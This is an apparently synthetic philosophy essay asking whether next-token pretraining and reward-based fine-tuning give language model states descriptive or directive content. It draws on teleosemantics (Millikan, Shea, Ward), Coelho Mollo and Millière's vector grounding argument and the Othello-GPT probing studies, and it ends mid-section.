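# Whether next-token pretraining and reinforcement fine-tuning give language models different directions of fit

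## How language models are trained, and what direction of fit means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. They then train it further on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks whose results a computer can check. Philosophers of mind and language distinguish representations that are supposed to match the world, such as beliefs and statements, from those that the world is supposed to come to match, such as desires and orders. They call this a difference in direction of fit.

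One family of theories offers a way to connect training with direction of fit. On these theories, the content of a state depends on its function, and its function depends on a history of selection or learning. If training is such a history, different kinds of training might give different functions to a model's internal states, the patterns of activation inside it that carry information or affect its output. Prediction might produce states that represent how things are, and reward might produce states that represent what to do.

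### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. The survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might put most of its probability on "be". These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. During training, a program compares the model's probabilities at each position in a document with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the weights to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable (Coelho Mollo and Millière 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). This first stage of training, called pretraining,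 often runs over trillions of words.

Suppose a document contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra, an inland city." After "is", a partly trained model might favour "Sydney". The update shifts some probability from "Sydney" to "Canberra", and the wrong guess has no other effect. At the next position, the input still reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra", because the training program always supplies the real text up to that point, a method called teacher forcing. The model therefore never has to continue its own output during pretraining.

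In pretraining, each next token comes from an existing document, so the model's output never affects its later input. When someone uses the finished model, there is no document to follow, so the software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "Sydney", the model now has to continue a text that names Sydney as the capital, and a remark about the Opera House becomes more likely than one about Parliament House.

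A base model is a model that has had only pretraining. It continues text and does little else reliably. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) prints what a strong base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, produced after the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output begins, correctly, with George W. Bush. It then covers the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law, John McCain, plant breeders' rights and the year 2009's place in the Gregorian calendar. This may be quite a good prediction of text, since plenty of web pages run on like that, but it is a poor answer to a question. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, adds that base models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately, including misinformation.

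### Training after pretraining

Everything that comes after pretraining is post-training, which Lambert divides into three methods.

In instruction tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good responses. One item might pair the question "Who was president of the United States in 2006?" with the reply "George W. Bush", after which the text stops. As in pretraining, each update raises the probability of the token that actually comes next, but the documents are chosen differently. The model learns to follow the format of a conversation and to answer prompts.

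Before preference tuning, a language model has learned little about which of two acceptable answers is better. For example, if a child asks why the sky is blue, a human judge prefers a plain explanation to one full of optics. Developers use thousands of such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to responses that people would prefer. The language model then writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert thinks its effects mostly concern style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

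Direct preference optimisation uses the same comparisons without a reward model. It changes the weights to make the plain response more probable relative to the one full of optics than it was before this training began. In the standard version, both responses come from a data set that developers collected in advance, so the model generates no text during training.

Task-reward training, the newest of the methods, replaces the judge with a check of whether the output is correct. The model receives, say, a mathematics problem whose answer is 204. It writes out a solution, possibly a very long one, and is rewarded if its final answer is 204. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the intermediate steps can take any form that leads to it. For programming problems, the check is usually a set of tests that the code must pass. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 is one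 of Lambert's main examples of this training at large scale.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning on examples, which teaches a model to reproduce answers from a prepared data set, from reinforcement learning, which gives it feedback on its own answers. This distinction does not match the one between pretraining and post-training, because instruction tuning is part of post-training but still trains the model to predict existing text. Direct preference optimisation is harder to classify, since a human preference decides which response becomes more probable but the model generates neither response during training. Reinforcement learning is the only one of these methods in which the model produces an output and is then updated according to how well it did, whether the reward comes from a reward model or a checker. Any claim about what "fine-tuning"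 does to a model's states therefore has to specify the kind of fine-tuning.

### The shopper and the detective

The standard illustration of direction of fit comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a book about what it is to act intentionally. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. At the checkout, their lists may contain the same items.

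Suppose the man's list has butter on it but his basket contains margarine. He has made a mistake in what he did, and changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list would not correct it. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket contains margarine, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word does correct it. The man's basket is supposed to match his list whether he wrote the list himself, in which case it expresses an intention, or his wife wrote it, in which case it works as an order. Anscombe did not use the phrase "direction of fit"; *Intention*, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the book, treats it as a later name for the difference she described.

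The detective's list has descriptive content, which represents how things are and can be true or false. The shopper's list has directive content. It specifies what to do or bring about, and the shopper can satisfy it or fail to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* draws the same distinction between kinds of utterance, grouping assertions and predictions with the detective's list and commands with the shopper's. Some utterances, such as thanking somebody, seem to belong to neither group, which is a reason not to assume that every state of a language model must have a direction of fit.

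Because the first stage of training is called next-token prediction, it matters how predictions differ from orders. A forecast of rain and an order to shut the door both concern something that has not happened yet. If the day stays dry and the door stays open, the world has failed to match the words in both cases. The forecast is then wrong, but the order is not, and the fault lies with whoever should have shut the door. The wording often does not settle whether a sentence is a prediction or an order. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or even a threat. Early in her book, Anscombe refuses to base an account of expressions of intention on an intuitive grasp of how they differ from predictions.

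So we cannot determine the direction of fit of a model's internal states from its text alone, or from the fact that engineers call its output a prediction. The shopper's list and the detective's list differ in direction of fit because the two people use them for different purposes. No one uses a pattern of activation inside a network in this way, so if it is supposed to match something, or something is supposed to match it, that standard must come from something other than a user's purpose.

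### Functions and content

On what philosophers call the etiological or selected-effects view, a trait's function is the effect that explains, through past selection or learning, why the trait persists. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping is its function because animals whose hearts pumped blood survived and left descendants with hearts. The noise is a side effect, even though doctors find it useful, because it doesn't explain why there are hearts now. *Function and Teleology* gives a parallel from engineering: windscreen wipers are on a car because they can remove water, which makes removing water their function.

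The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes an influential definition of this kind, which the philosopher Karen Neander wrote for physiology. On her definition, an organ's function is to do what organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to favour the genotype behind the organ. Because the definition refers to the past, an organ can have a function it cannot now perform. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, and so counts as malfunctioning. The main rival, the causal-role view, identifies a part's function with what the part contributes to the working of a larger system. On versions that count only what a part is presently disposed to do, a gland that can no longer secrete melatonin no longer has that function,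 so it is hard to say what is wrong with it.

The same encyclopedia entry reports several proposals that extend the idea of selection from evolution over many generations to individual learning. Fred Dretske appealed to functions that a state acquires when conditioning recruits it for some task. Justin Garson has argued that it is enough if some items last longer than their competitors because of what they do, even when nothing makes copies of itself. These proposals could apply to artificial networks, whose states come from training and have no ancestors, but whether any part of training resembles selection closely enough is disputed.

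Teleosemantics is the family of theories on which a state's content depends on its function. Its main attraction is that it allows for error. Millière and Buckner describe a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies and sometimes by bees. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent flies-or-bees and could never be wrong. But if the state persisted in frogs because it responded to flies and so helped them feed, then its function is to respond to flies and its content concerns flies. When a bee triggers it, the frog misrepresents what is in front of it. A similar treatment should work for states that direct. If a motor command's function is to make the tongue snap and the tongue stays put, the command goes unfulfilled, and the failure lies in the execution. Specifying exactly what a state's history must contain for it to count as directing rather than describing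 takes more careful conditions than these.

### The two-stage thesis

These ideas suggest a two-stage thesis about language models: pretraining gives a model's internal states at most descriptive functions, and reward-based fine-tuning adds directive ones. In pretraining, the model's probabilities have to match an existing document, much as the detective's list has to match the basket. In reinforcement learning, the model's output is rewarded for what it achieves, such as a judge's approval or a passed test, rather than for matching a document. The states that last are those that helped to achieve that result, so they look more like the shopper's list.

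The thesis includes the words "at most" because its first half is open to doubt. Millière and Buckner think that next-token prediction does not, on its face, seem able to give internal states the function of carrying information about anything outside language. If so, a base model's states might describe only text. Under the thesis, reward training "adds" directive functions, so any descriptive functions a model gained in pretraining can survive alongside them.

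The thesis is reconstructed from claims made in different places, and no known published work defends all of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider what pretraining and fine-tuning each do for a model's internal states, but they ask whether those states are about the world at all, which leaves direction of fit open. In a later summary of their argument, they hold that fine-tuning for norms such as factual accuracy can make internal states be about the world and, more tentatively, that text prediction alone can sometimes do so in narrow domains such as board games. Their claim about fine-tuning also doesn't fit the thesis neatly, because accuracy is what one wants from the detective, so a reward for accurate answers could well strengthen descriptive states.

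Millière and Buckner warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that because developers trained a model to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. It would be just as hasty to infer that because developers trained a model with rewards, its states must function as instructions. After a poor score in either kind of training, the program changes the model's weights and leaves the document, the judge and the test as they were, so on the surface both kinds adjust the model to fit something else. The question is whether predicting text and earning rewards still leave a model with states that have different functions.

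## When a state describes and when it directs

When a hen finds food, she makes a distinctive call, and her chicks run to her and eat. The philosopher Ruth Millikan uses this call to show how a signal can get its content from its history. In the theory she set out in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), every representation has a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it. The producer of the call is the mechanism in the hen that makes it, and the consumer is the mechanism in each chick that makes the chick run in response. Both mechanisms have selected-effects functions, because hens that called and chicks that ran left more descendants.

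The consumer's behaviour determines what the call is about. Suppose hens also call when excited, and the call accompanies excitement at least as reliably as it accompanies food. The call is still about food, because running to an excited hen has fed chicks only when there was food beside her. The chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives the same account of monkey alarm calls, in which the behaviour of the responding monkeys determines the conditions under which a call is true.

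### The conditions

Millikan's (1995) *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* sets separate conditions for directive and descriptive states. A state is directive if its function is to guide its consumers to bring about the condition it specifies. Desires are directive even if most of them go unsatisfied, just as the eyeblink reflex has the function of keeping grit out of the eye even though most blinks keep nothing out.

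A descriptive state's truth condition is whatever must hold for its consumers to perform their own functions when the state guides them in the way selection shaped them to be guided. Someone who wants to stay dry and believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet will go to the closet. The belief helps only if the umbrella is there, and believing it does not put the umbrella there. Chicks also need gravity to run, so Millikan's theory uses the least detailed explanation of how the consumers succeeded in the past. For the chicks, that explanation includes food but not gravity.

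The hen's call meets both conditions. Its function is to bring the chicks to food, so it directs them to come and eat. It also describes food as being there, because running to the hen feeds the chicks only if there is food beside her. The call is true but unsatisfied if there is food and the chicks stay where they are, and it is false if there is no food, even if they come.

Nicholas Shea's 2018 account keeps the appeal to history but does not require a consumer that reads the signal. This makes it easier to apply to brains and artificial networks, where many parts interact and a consumer may be hard to pick out. Shea starts from task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly across a range of circumstances and that have been stabilised by natural selection, learning or a contribution to the organism's survival. An internal component can have content if it correlates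 with some condition, C, and the correlation directly helps to explain how the system performs its task functions. The component has the directive content "produce C" if its producing C is part of that explanation. It has the descriptive content "C obtains" if C's obtaining while the component is active is part of the explanation, and the explanation does not depend on the component producing C.

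Without the last clause, every directive state would count as a description of its own success. A state that gets an animal to find sugar makes it more likely that the animal will have sugar, but this alone does not make the state a report about sugar. Some directive states do also describe. When a person raises an arm, muscles in the legs and trunk tense before any feedback from the arm arrives, because the systems that control balance respond to the motor command itself. Those systems would work just as well if the command only indicated that the arm was about to rise. So the command directs the arm to rise and also, for the balance systems, describes the arm as about to rise.

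On Shea's conditions, as on Millikan's, the hen's call both describes and directs. The call helps feed the chicks because it brings them to the hen and because there is food there, which the call did not cause. Shea rejects the simpler rule that a state describes if inputs cause it and directs if it causes outputs. That rule would be useless for a language model anyway, since nearly every state inside one is caused by the input and affects the output.

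### Pushmi-pullyu representations

Millikan uses the term "pushmi-pullyu representation" for a state like the hen's call, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. Such a state is simpler than a belief joined to a desire. The call leads straight to running, and where the food is determines where the chick runs. The chick does not have to form a belief about where the food is, recall that it wants to eat and work out that it should go there. An animal can use pure descriptions and pure goals only by combining them, which requires a capacity for practical inference. Millikan therefore expects pure beliefs and pure desires to have evolved later than pushmi-pullyus.

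Millikan also finds pushmi-pullyus in people. An intention to catch the six o'clock train guides what a traveller does, and the traveller also relies on it as a fact when deciding what time to have dinner. The intention describes and directs the same thing, whereas the hen's call describes one thing (food) and directs another (coming to eat). The military order "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" has the grammar of a statement, and Millikan thinks its function is to give the soldier such an intention directly. On her view, a sentence can therefore be a prediction and an order at once.

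This is a problem for the two-stage thesis, on which description comes first and reward training adds direction later. Millikan's order is evolutionary, and training a network may not repeat it. But if the simplest representations both describe and direct, we shouldn't presume that a simple state acquired in pretraining only describes. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to one algorithm for making word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a network, and concludes that these embeddings are pushmi-pullyus that describe the contexts in which words appear. If Mallory is right, learning from text can produce states with a directive side before any reward training.

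Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that a theory like Millikan's allows only pushmi-pullyus. On such a theory, every representation has a consumer with a function to perform. The representation has descriptive content because some condition must have held for the consumer to succeed, and it has directive content because it is supposed to get the consumer to do its part. The argument doesn't depend on hens or simple signals, so it would rule out pure beliefs and pure desires.

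One answer is that a state directs only when its consumer responds more or less automatically. A belief about an umbrella can lead to many different actions, so it directs none of them. Artiga objects that the belief's descriptive content depends on what its consumers are supposed to do. Without a definite set of effects, nothing would settle which condition the belief represents. Shea's better answer is to deny that the whole set of possible actions is a content, because the fact that the belief leads to one or another of them does not help explain how anyone stays dry. Millikan has also replied that the argument rests on misunderstandings of her position.

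If Artiga is right about Millikan's theory, the theory implies that every representation pretraining creates both describes and directs, and that the two-stage thesis is therefore false. The thesis could still be true on Shea's account, because states that only describe or only direct can occur even in fairly simple systems. In one experiment he discusses, monkeys had to respond to either the colour or the motion of a display, depending on the context. By his criteria, one state in the prefrontal cortex described both features of the display, and a later one directed the choice of left or right.

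A single state can also change roles. Neurons called place cells describe where a rat is by firing when it is at a particular location. Shea suggests that if the rat's brain used the same cell to mark a target, and moved the rat to reduce the difference between its present position and that target, the cell would direct the rat there. A feature of a language model might likewise describe in one context and direct in another, depending on how the rest of the network uses it.

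### Triggers

A state that affects behaviour may not represent anything. The philosopher William Ramsey raised a general version of this problem in 2007 as the Job Description Challenge, which is to explain what a state must do in a system to work as a representation there. He thinks reliably responding to something is not enough. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but we would not say that its role is to represent them.

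Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, points out that Ramsey and most other philosophers discuss this question with descriptive examples, such as a neuron that detects edges. Their answers do not carry over well to states that direct a system's behaviour, which, for instance, need not track anything in the environment. But there is also a danger of finding directive representations everywhere. When a spinal motoneuron fires, the muscle it connects to becomes more likely to contract, and calling the firing a command to contract would add nothing to the causal explanation. Ward calls a state that reliably causes a specific behaviour a trigger, and holds that a mere trigger is not a representation.

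On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it contributes specifically to some outcome and could do so through different behaviours. Ward calls the second requirement decouplability. For example, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, an area that prepares movements, can lead the animal to grasp a slippery object with one set of finger movements and an awkwardly shaped object with another. If the state always produced the same movement, we could explain its contribution by tracing causes, without mentioning content. Since the movements vary, it helps to say that the state represents grasping, because this explains how the monkey can grasp things in different conditions.

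The state's contribution to the outcome has to be specific, meaning roughly that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. Throwing a ball requires balance, which parts of the cerebellum maintain, but those parts do not represent throwing a ball because they contribute in the same general way to all sorts of actions.

Outcomes and behaviours can be large or small. A person can buy a train ticket by going to the ticket office, using a website or paying the conductor, and the intention to buy one is a directive representation just as the premotor state is. A state qualifies as directive if it could bring about its outcome in several ways, even if it has always done so in the same way. A premotor state that has always produced the same grasp still qualifies if it would produce a different one after the loss of a finger, or with an obstacle in the arm's path. A record of what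 a state has done so far is therefore not enough on its own to show that the state is a trigger.

Ward's account is stricter than Shea's, which counts a motor program for a particular movement as directive because producing that movement helps to explain the system's success. Ward would also require that the program be able to reach its outcome in more than one way. The hen's call meets this requirement, since chicks on opposite sides of the hen have to run in different directions to reach the same food.

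### Ward and Price

Ward's nearest predecessor is Carolyn Price, who also holds, in *Functions in Mind* (2001), that we should attribute directive content only where it explains something. For Price, it must explain why a piece of behaviour was appropriate. The movement of the blood always has the same function, to distribute oxygen and nutrients, so we can explain it without attributing directive content to the heart. Raising an arm has no fixed function, so to see why it was appropriate on some occasion, we need to know the person's goal.

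Ward finds two proposals in Price's text. According to one, a system has directive content if it selects among movements that serve different functions on different occasions. Ward objects that this condition specifies too little about what goes on inside the system. A bacterium's flagellum moves it away from danger at one time and towards food at another. The function varies, but the mechanism behind the movement could be so simple that nothing in it represents a goal.

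On the other reading, different internal states must also prompt the movement when it serves different functions. When honeybees find nectar, they dance in the hive, which sends other bees to the right place. The same flying movement might take a bee to either of two locations, depending on the wind, and the dance it followed determines which one it is meant to reach. Price's account therefore needs several states that can cause the same behaviour. Ward agrees that the dance is a directive representation, but requires one state that can cause several behaviours, as when one dance gets bees to one location by whatever flying the wind makes necessary.

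Price and Ward disagree about whether an animal that returns to its birthplace to mate has a representation of that goal. Price sees no goal for its navigation system to represent, because the system always has the same function. Ward thinks the system could well contain such a representation, if a single state makes the animal swim when it is in water and fly when it is in the air. Ward seems right, because it would be strange to deny that an animal has a goal when it can reach the same destination by many routes, merely because it never goes anywhere else. Price's text is not entirely clear, though, and Ward notes that in places it comes close to Ward's own view.

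### Objections to Ward's account

The most serious difficulty is how to count behaviours. A motoneuron connects to its muscle at several junctions, so perhaps it has several ways of making the muscle contract. A heart can beat at 80 or 90 times a minute, and perhaps those are different behaviours. If every difference counts, the triggers qualify as representations again. Ward points out that accounts of perception face the same problem, since an object a millimetre further away is in some sense a different stimulus.

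Ward sketches two possible solutions. The first is that explanatory context might determine which differences count, as physiologists usually have no reason to distinguish contractions by the junctions involved. But then whether something is a representation would depend on who is explaining what. The second is that two behaviours might count as different only if the system that uses the state treats them differently, but it is hard to say what treating them differently means without assuming what the account is meant to explain. Ward leaves the matter open. The clear cases are unaffected, but the account will give no firm answer about some states.

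Another objection is that Ward has the connection with behaviour backwards. In a tradition going back to David Lewis's 1969 work on signalling, a signal is directive if the receiver always acts on it in the same way, and descriptive if the receiver has to deliberate. A tight link with behaviour then marks a signal as directive. Ward replies that these theories assume that a signal is a representation and only classify which kind it is. If a tight link were the test of whether something represents at all, the heart would again count as representing something.

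The conflict here may be smaller than it seems, because a directive state can be tightly linked to an outcome and loosely linked to the movements that produce it, as the bee dance is. Ward's own account is causal and requires no history, but Ward allows that a teleosemanticist could adopt a version in which the state must have the function of bringing about the outcome. That version is the one that bears on the two-stage thesis, which concerns functions that come from training.

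Ward's account implies that many states neuroscientists routinely describe as motor commands or goals have no content. Ward accepts this, and argues that scientists use the word "represent" too freely and are often unsure when it applies. Those who find Ward's account too strict can adopt Shea's looser conditions, but these give a weaker notion of directing.

### Three tests for a model's internal state

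These accounts suggest three things to find out about an internal state of a language model before calling it directive.

1. What uses it? Some later part of the network must behave differently because of the state. A pattern that researchers can detect but that the network never uses has no job there.
2. What outcome did training select it to bring about? The state's producing that outcome must help to explain why training kept it. If the state helped only when some condition already held, that is evidence of descriptive content instead.
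3. Does it serve that outcome by varied means? When circumstances change, the same state should lead to different outputs that still reach the outcome.

A state that makes "Canberra" more probable after the words "The capital of Australia is" passes the first test, because the network's last step uses it to compute the probabilities. It less clearly passes the second test. In pretraining, the state reduced the model's error when the document continued with "Canberra", but it had no part in putting the word there. By Shea's conditions, this suggests that the state describes how the text continues.

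Shea's conditions may also give the state a thin directive content, something like "make 'Canberra' probable". He reaches a similar conclusion about ALCOVE, a network model of how people learn categories. Its output states describe an object as belonging to type A and also direct the system to put it in box A. But this sort of directive content cannot distinguish reward training from pretraining. A language model outputs only token probabilities, so whichever stage of training produced a state, if it affects the output, it makes some tokens more probable and others less.

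By the third test, the Canberra state looks like the motoneuron, because it makes one event more likely in one way. It may raise the probability from 40 to 90 per cent in one context and from 30 to 80 in another, but that difference is no more a choice of means than a change in heart rate is. A state that keeps sentences grammatical would do no better, because it would help the model give correct answers only in the way that balance helps someone throw a ball. A more promising candidate would be a state that steered a line of verse towards a particular rhyme, using different words depending on how the line began.

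## Coelho Mollo and Millière on how training makes states be about the world

A state that makes "Canberra" more probable might describe only how a document continues, or also a fact about Australia. In "The Vector Grounding Problem", Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a language model states that are about the world, even if the model has only received text. They posted the paper as a preprint in 2023, revised it heavily in 2025, and published it in *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* in February 2026.

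The title adapts a puzzle from 1990, when the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where looking up a word leads only to more words. A language model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but it seems to be in much the same position.

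In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compared a language model to a very clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways on neighbouring islands. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and replies itself. It may send a sensible-looking message about coconuts, but intuitively the message means something only to the castaway who reads it.

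Coelho Mollo and Millière think this intuition is wrong about at least some language models. They are not arguing that these models understand language or have beliefs. Neurons in the visual cortex represent the edges of objects without understanding what an edge is, and a model's states could represent things in the same way. They also don't think adding pictures would solve the problem. Connecting the word "dog" to an image of a dog connects one representation to another, which leaves unexplained what makes the image represent dogs.

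### The premises

Their argument rests on four premises:

1. An internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and selection or learning gave the state the function of carrying it.
2. Some internal states of language models carry information about the world, and the models use it.
3. Training is a kind of selection, which keeps internal states because of what they do.
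4. Some training keeps states because the information they carry about the world helps the model succeed.

It follows that some states of language models are about the world. If those states help cause the model's answers, the answers are about the world too, even if nobody interprets them.

The first premise combines ideas that Coelho Mollo and Millière think teleosemantic theories, including Millikan's and Shea's, have in common. It makes history essential, so a network that acquired a trained model's exact weights by chance would have no states about anything, however well it answered questions.

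### Information that reaches a model through text

Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. Text carries information about the world in a similar way, since the people who write it see, handle and talk about things. For example, they tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and to put words for closely related things near each other.

The connection between a model and the world is therefore indirect, but many of our own connections to the world are too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts are still about uranium because they learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as another link in this kind of chain.

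There is good evidence that models pick up such information. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Liétard and colleagues tried to predict the coordinates of cities, and whether two countries share a border, from the internal states of several language models. The predictions were better than chance for every model, and better for larger models than for smaller ones.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a correspondence between a model's states and some part of the world can give those states representational content only if it plays the right role. The paper treats the models' restriction to text as the main challenge, but concludes that they may well represent the world, and that whether they do is a question for experiments.

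Every effect carries information about its causes, so the Canberra state will carry some about Australia, some about the habits of people who write about Australia, and some about which websites the developers copied. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the easiest part of their case. To decide which of these the state is about, they need to know why training kept it.

### Proximate and ultimate functions

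When a bee triggers the frog's internal state that represents flies, that state misrepresents what is in front of the frog. Coelho Mollo and Millière need a similar standard of correctness for language models, so that a state can be wrong about the world and not just about the next token.

They distinguish two levels of function. A model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and its success at this is judged only against the text. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing something accurately or solving a practical problem. Similarly, a clerk typing an address one key at a time may press every key correctly, but the letter will still go to the wrong house if the customer has moved.

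Coelho Mollo and Millière define ultimate functions as goals that the model "is tasked with achieving", which leaves it unclear who sets the task. Developers may want true answers, but on a selected-effects view, their wishes give an internal state a function only if those wishes affected which states training kept. So we need to find a point in training where success at something beyond predicting text affected this selection.

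### Judges who care only about truth

Preference tuning is their most straightforward candidate. They describe a toy case that starts with a pretrained, instruction-tuned model. Developers collect pairs of answers, and judges rank each pair solely by which answer contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimisation then tunes the model towards the more accurate answers while constraining it to stay close to its earlier behaviour.

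Suppose judges compare two answers, one naming Canberra as Australia's capital and the other naming Sydney. One state inside the model might carry information about which city is the capital, and another about which city's name appears more often near the word "Australia". If the second state favours Sydney, relying on it leads to the answer the judges rejected, so tuning will tend to weaken its influence and strengthen that of the first. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the first state has the function of tracking a fact about the world, because the model succeeded by tracking that fact.

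Training can give a state a function even if the model doesn't become very accurate. If the model later gives a false answer about some capital, the state has failed to do what training selected it to do, just as the frog's state fails when it responds to a bee. Grindrod has objected that fine-tuning is too marginal a part of training to determine whether the model's states have content, but on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, whether a procedure gives those states a function doesn't depend on how much it improves the model.

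A harder problem is that judges can only reward answers they believe are correct. If every judge thought Sydney was Australia's capital, fine-tuning on their judgments would strengthen the states that lead the model to answer "Sydney". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that the features of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, also holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

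Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a judge is another link in the causal chain between the world and the model. When a teacher marks a geography test, the pupils learn about Australia, even though the marks depend on what the teacher believes. This seems right as long as the teacher's correctness helps explain the marks. It is less convincing where the judges can't tell what is true. Given two long answers about a rare disease, they may prefer the more fluent one, and the states that training preserves will then track what sounds authoritative. Tuning for accuracy could therefore make states be about the world on some topics but not others. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede something similar when they limit their claim to domains where preference tuning emphasised accuracy.

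This dispute matters less for direction of fit. If a state tracks what judges believe about Australia, it is about people rather than cities, but it is still descriptive.

### Why tracking hidden causes makes prediction cheaper

More controversially, Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that pretraining on text prediction can sometimes select for states about the world without help from judges. Their argument starts from how pretraining measures error. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, the loss at that position is −log *p*. In base 2, a probability of 0.4 for "Canberra" gives a loss of about 1.32 bits, and 0.9 gives about 0.15. Training reduces the average loss over the collection of documents.

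Bits also measure the size of a file. Delétang and colleagues showed in 2024 that finding the model with the lowest loss is mathematically equivalent to finding the most efficient way to compress the text. A program that compresses documents using the model's probabilities needs few bits for tokens to which the model gave high probability and more for tokens to which it gave low probability.

A network could reduce its loss by memorising the documents, but this would use a great deal of its capacity because people write an enormous number of different sentences that reflect the same fact. They write that Canberra is the capital, that the prime minister flew back to Canberra, or that an ambassador has moved there from Wellington. A single state that registers which city is the capital could help the network predict all of these sentences. Such a state saves more capacity the more sentences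 there are per fact, so training should favour states that track the hidden causes of the text.

This is a good reason to expect that a large model tracks something behind the words, but a weaker reason to expect that it tracks the world. The causes of a document include its author's mistakes, loyalties and sense of humour, and a model that predicted only true statements would do badly on propaganda and novels. If half the writers on some website believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model lowers its loss by working out which half the writer of a given text belongs to. Efficient prediction might lead to one state for the fact and others for what people believe about it, or only to states for what people believe.

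### Othello-GPT

The best evidence that prediction can produce states that track something other than words comes from the board game Othello. Two people play it on 64 squares, one with black discs and one with white, starting with four discs in the middle. Each new disc flips any opposing discs it encloses in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one.

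Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style network on transcripts of Othello games. The transcripts contained only the moves, and nobody told the network the rules or that there was a board. The network learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. There are far too many possible games to memorise, so it must have found a more general method.

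Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network, which has eight layers and represents each move at each layer with 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The transcripts came from a program that chose at random among the legal moves, so they contained no strategy for the network to imitate. This makes Othello-GPT unlike game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which was trained to win.

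To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, separate classifiers that predict from the network's activations whether a square is black, white or empty. Linear probes, which just add up weighted activations, did poorly, and more complicated ones did well. But a sufficiently powerful probe might compute the position even if the network didn't. So Li and colleagues also changed the activations to encode a different position, and the network's predictions changed to match.

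Nanda and colleagues then found a simpler code, in which the network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of whoever moves next. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, which explains why linear probes for black discs worked poorly. Linear probes for the new categories worked, and Nanda and colleagues could change how a square was recorded by simple vector arithmetic on the network's activations.

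Suppose the player to move has a disc on A4, the opponent has discs on B4 and C4, and D4 is empty. D4 is a legal move because a disc there would enclose the opponent's two. If C4 held the player's own disc instead, a disc on D4 would enclose nothing in that row, and the move would be illegal unless it flipped discs in another direction. When the experimenters changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predictions of legal moves changed accordingly, even though the input transcript was unchanged.

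*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. Yuan and Søgaard trained each model to predict moves, then recovered the layout of the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needed no labelled examples. The models also learned very similar features of the board, so the result does not seem to be peculiar to one small network.

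According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the board states persisted in training because they helped the network predict legal moves, and they could help only by matching the position. The states' function is therefore to carry information about the board. They also clearly meet Shea's conditions for descriptive content. The network uses them, and their accuracy explains its success. It never places a disc, so nothing it does during training makes the position match them.

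### Why the conclusion covers only some domains

In the 2023 text, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that games have little worlds of their own. Pieces and positions are not parts of language, and the rules governing them are not about notation. They are responding to the worry that an Othello board may be too slight to count as the world, particularly when a program generated the games and no one placed discs on a board.

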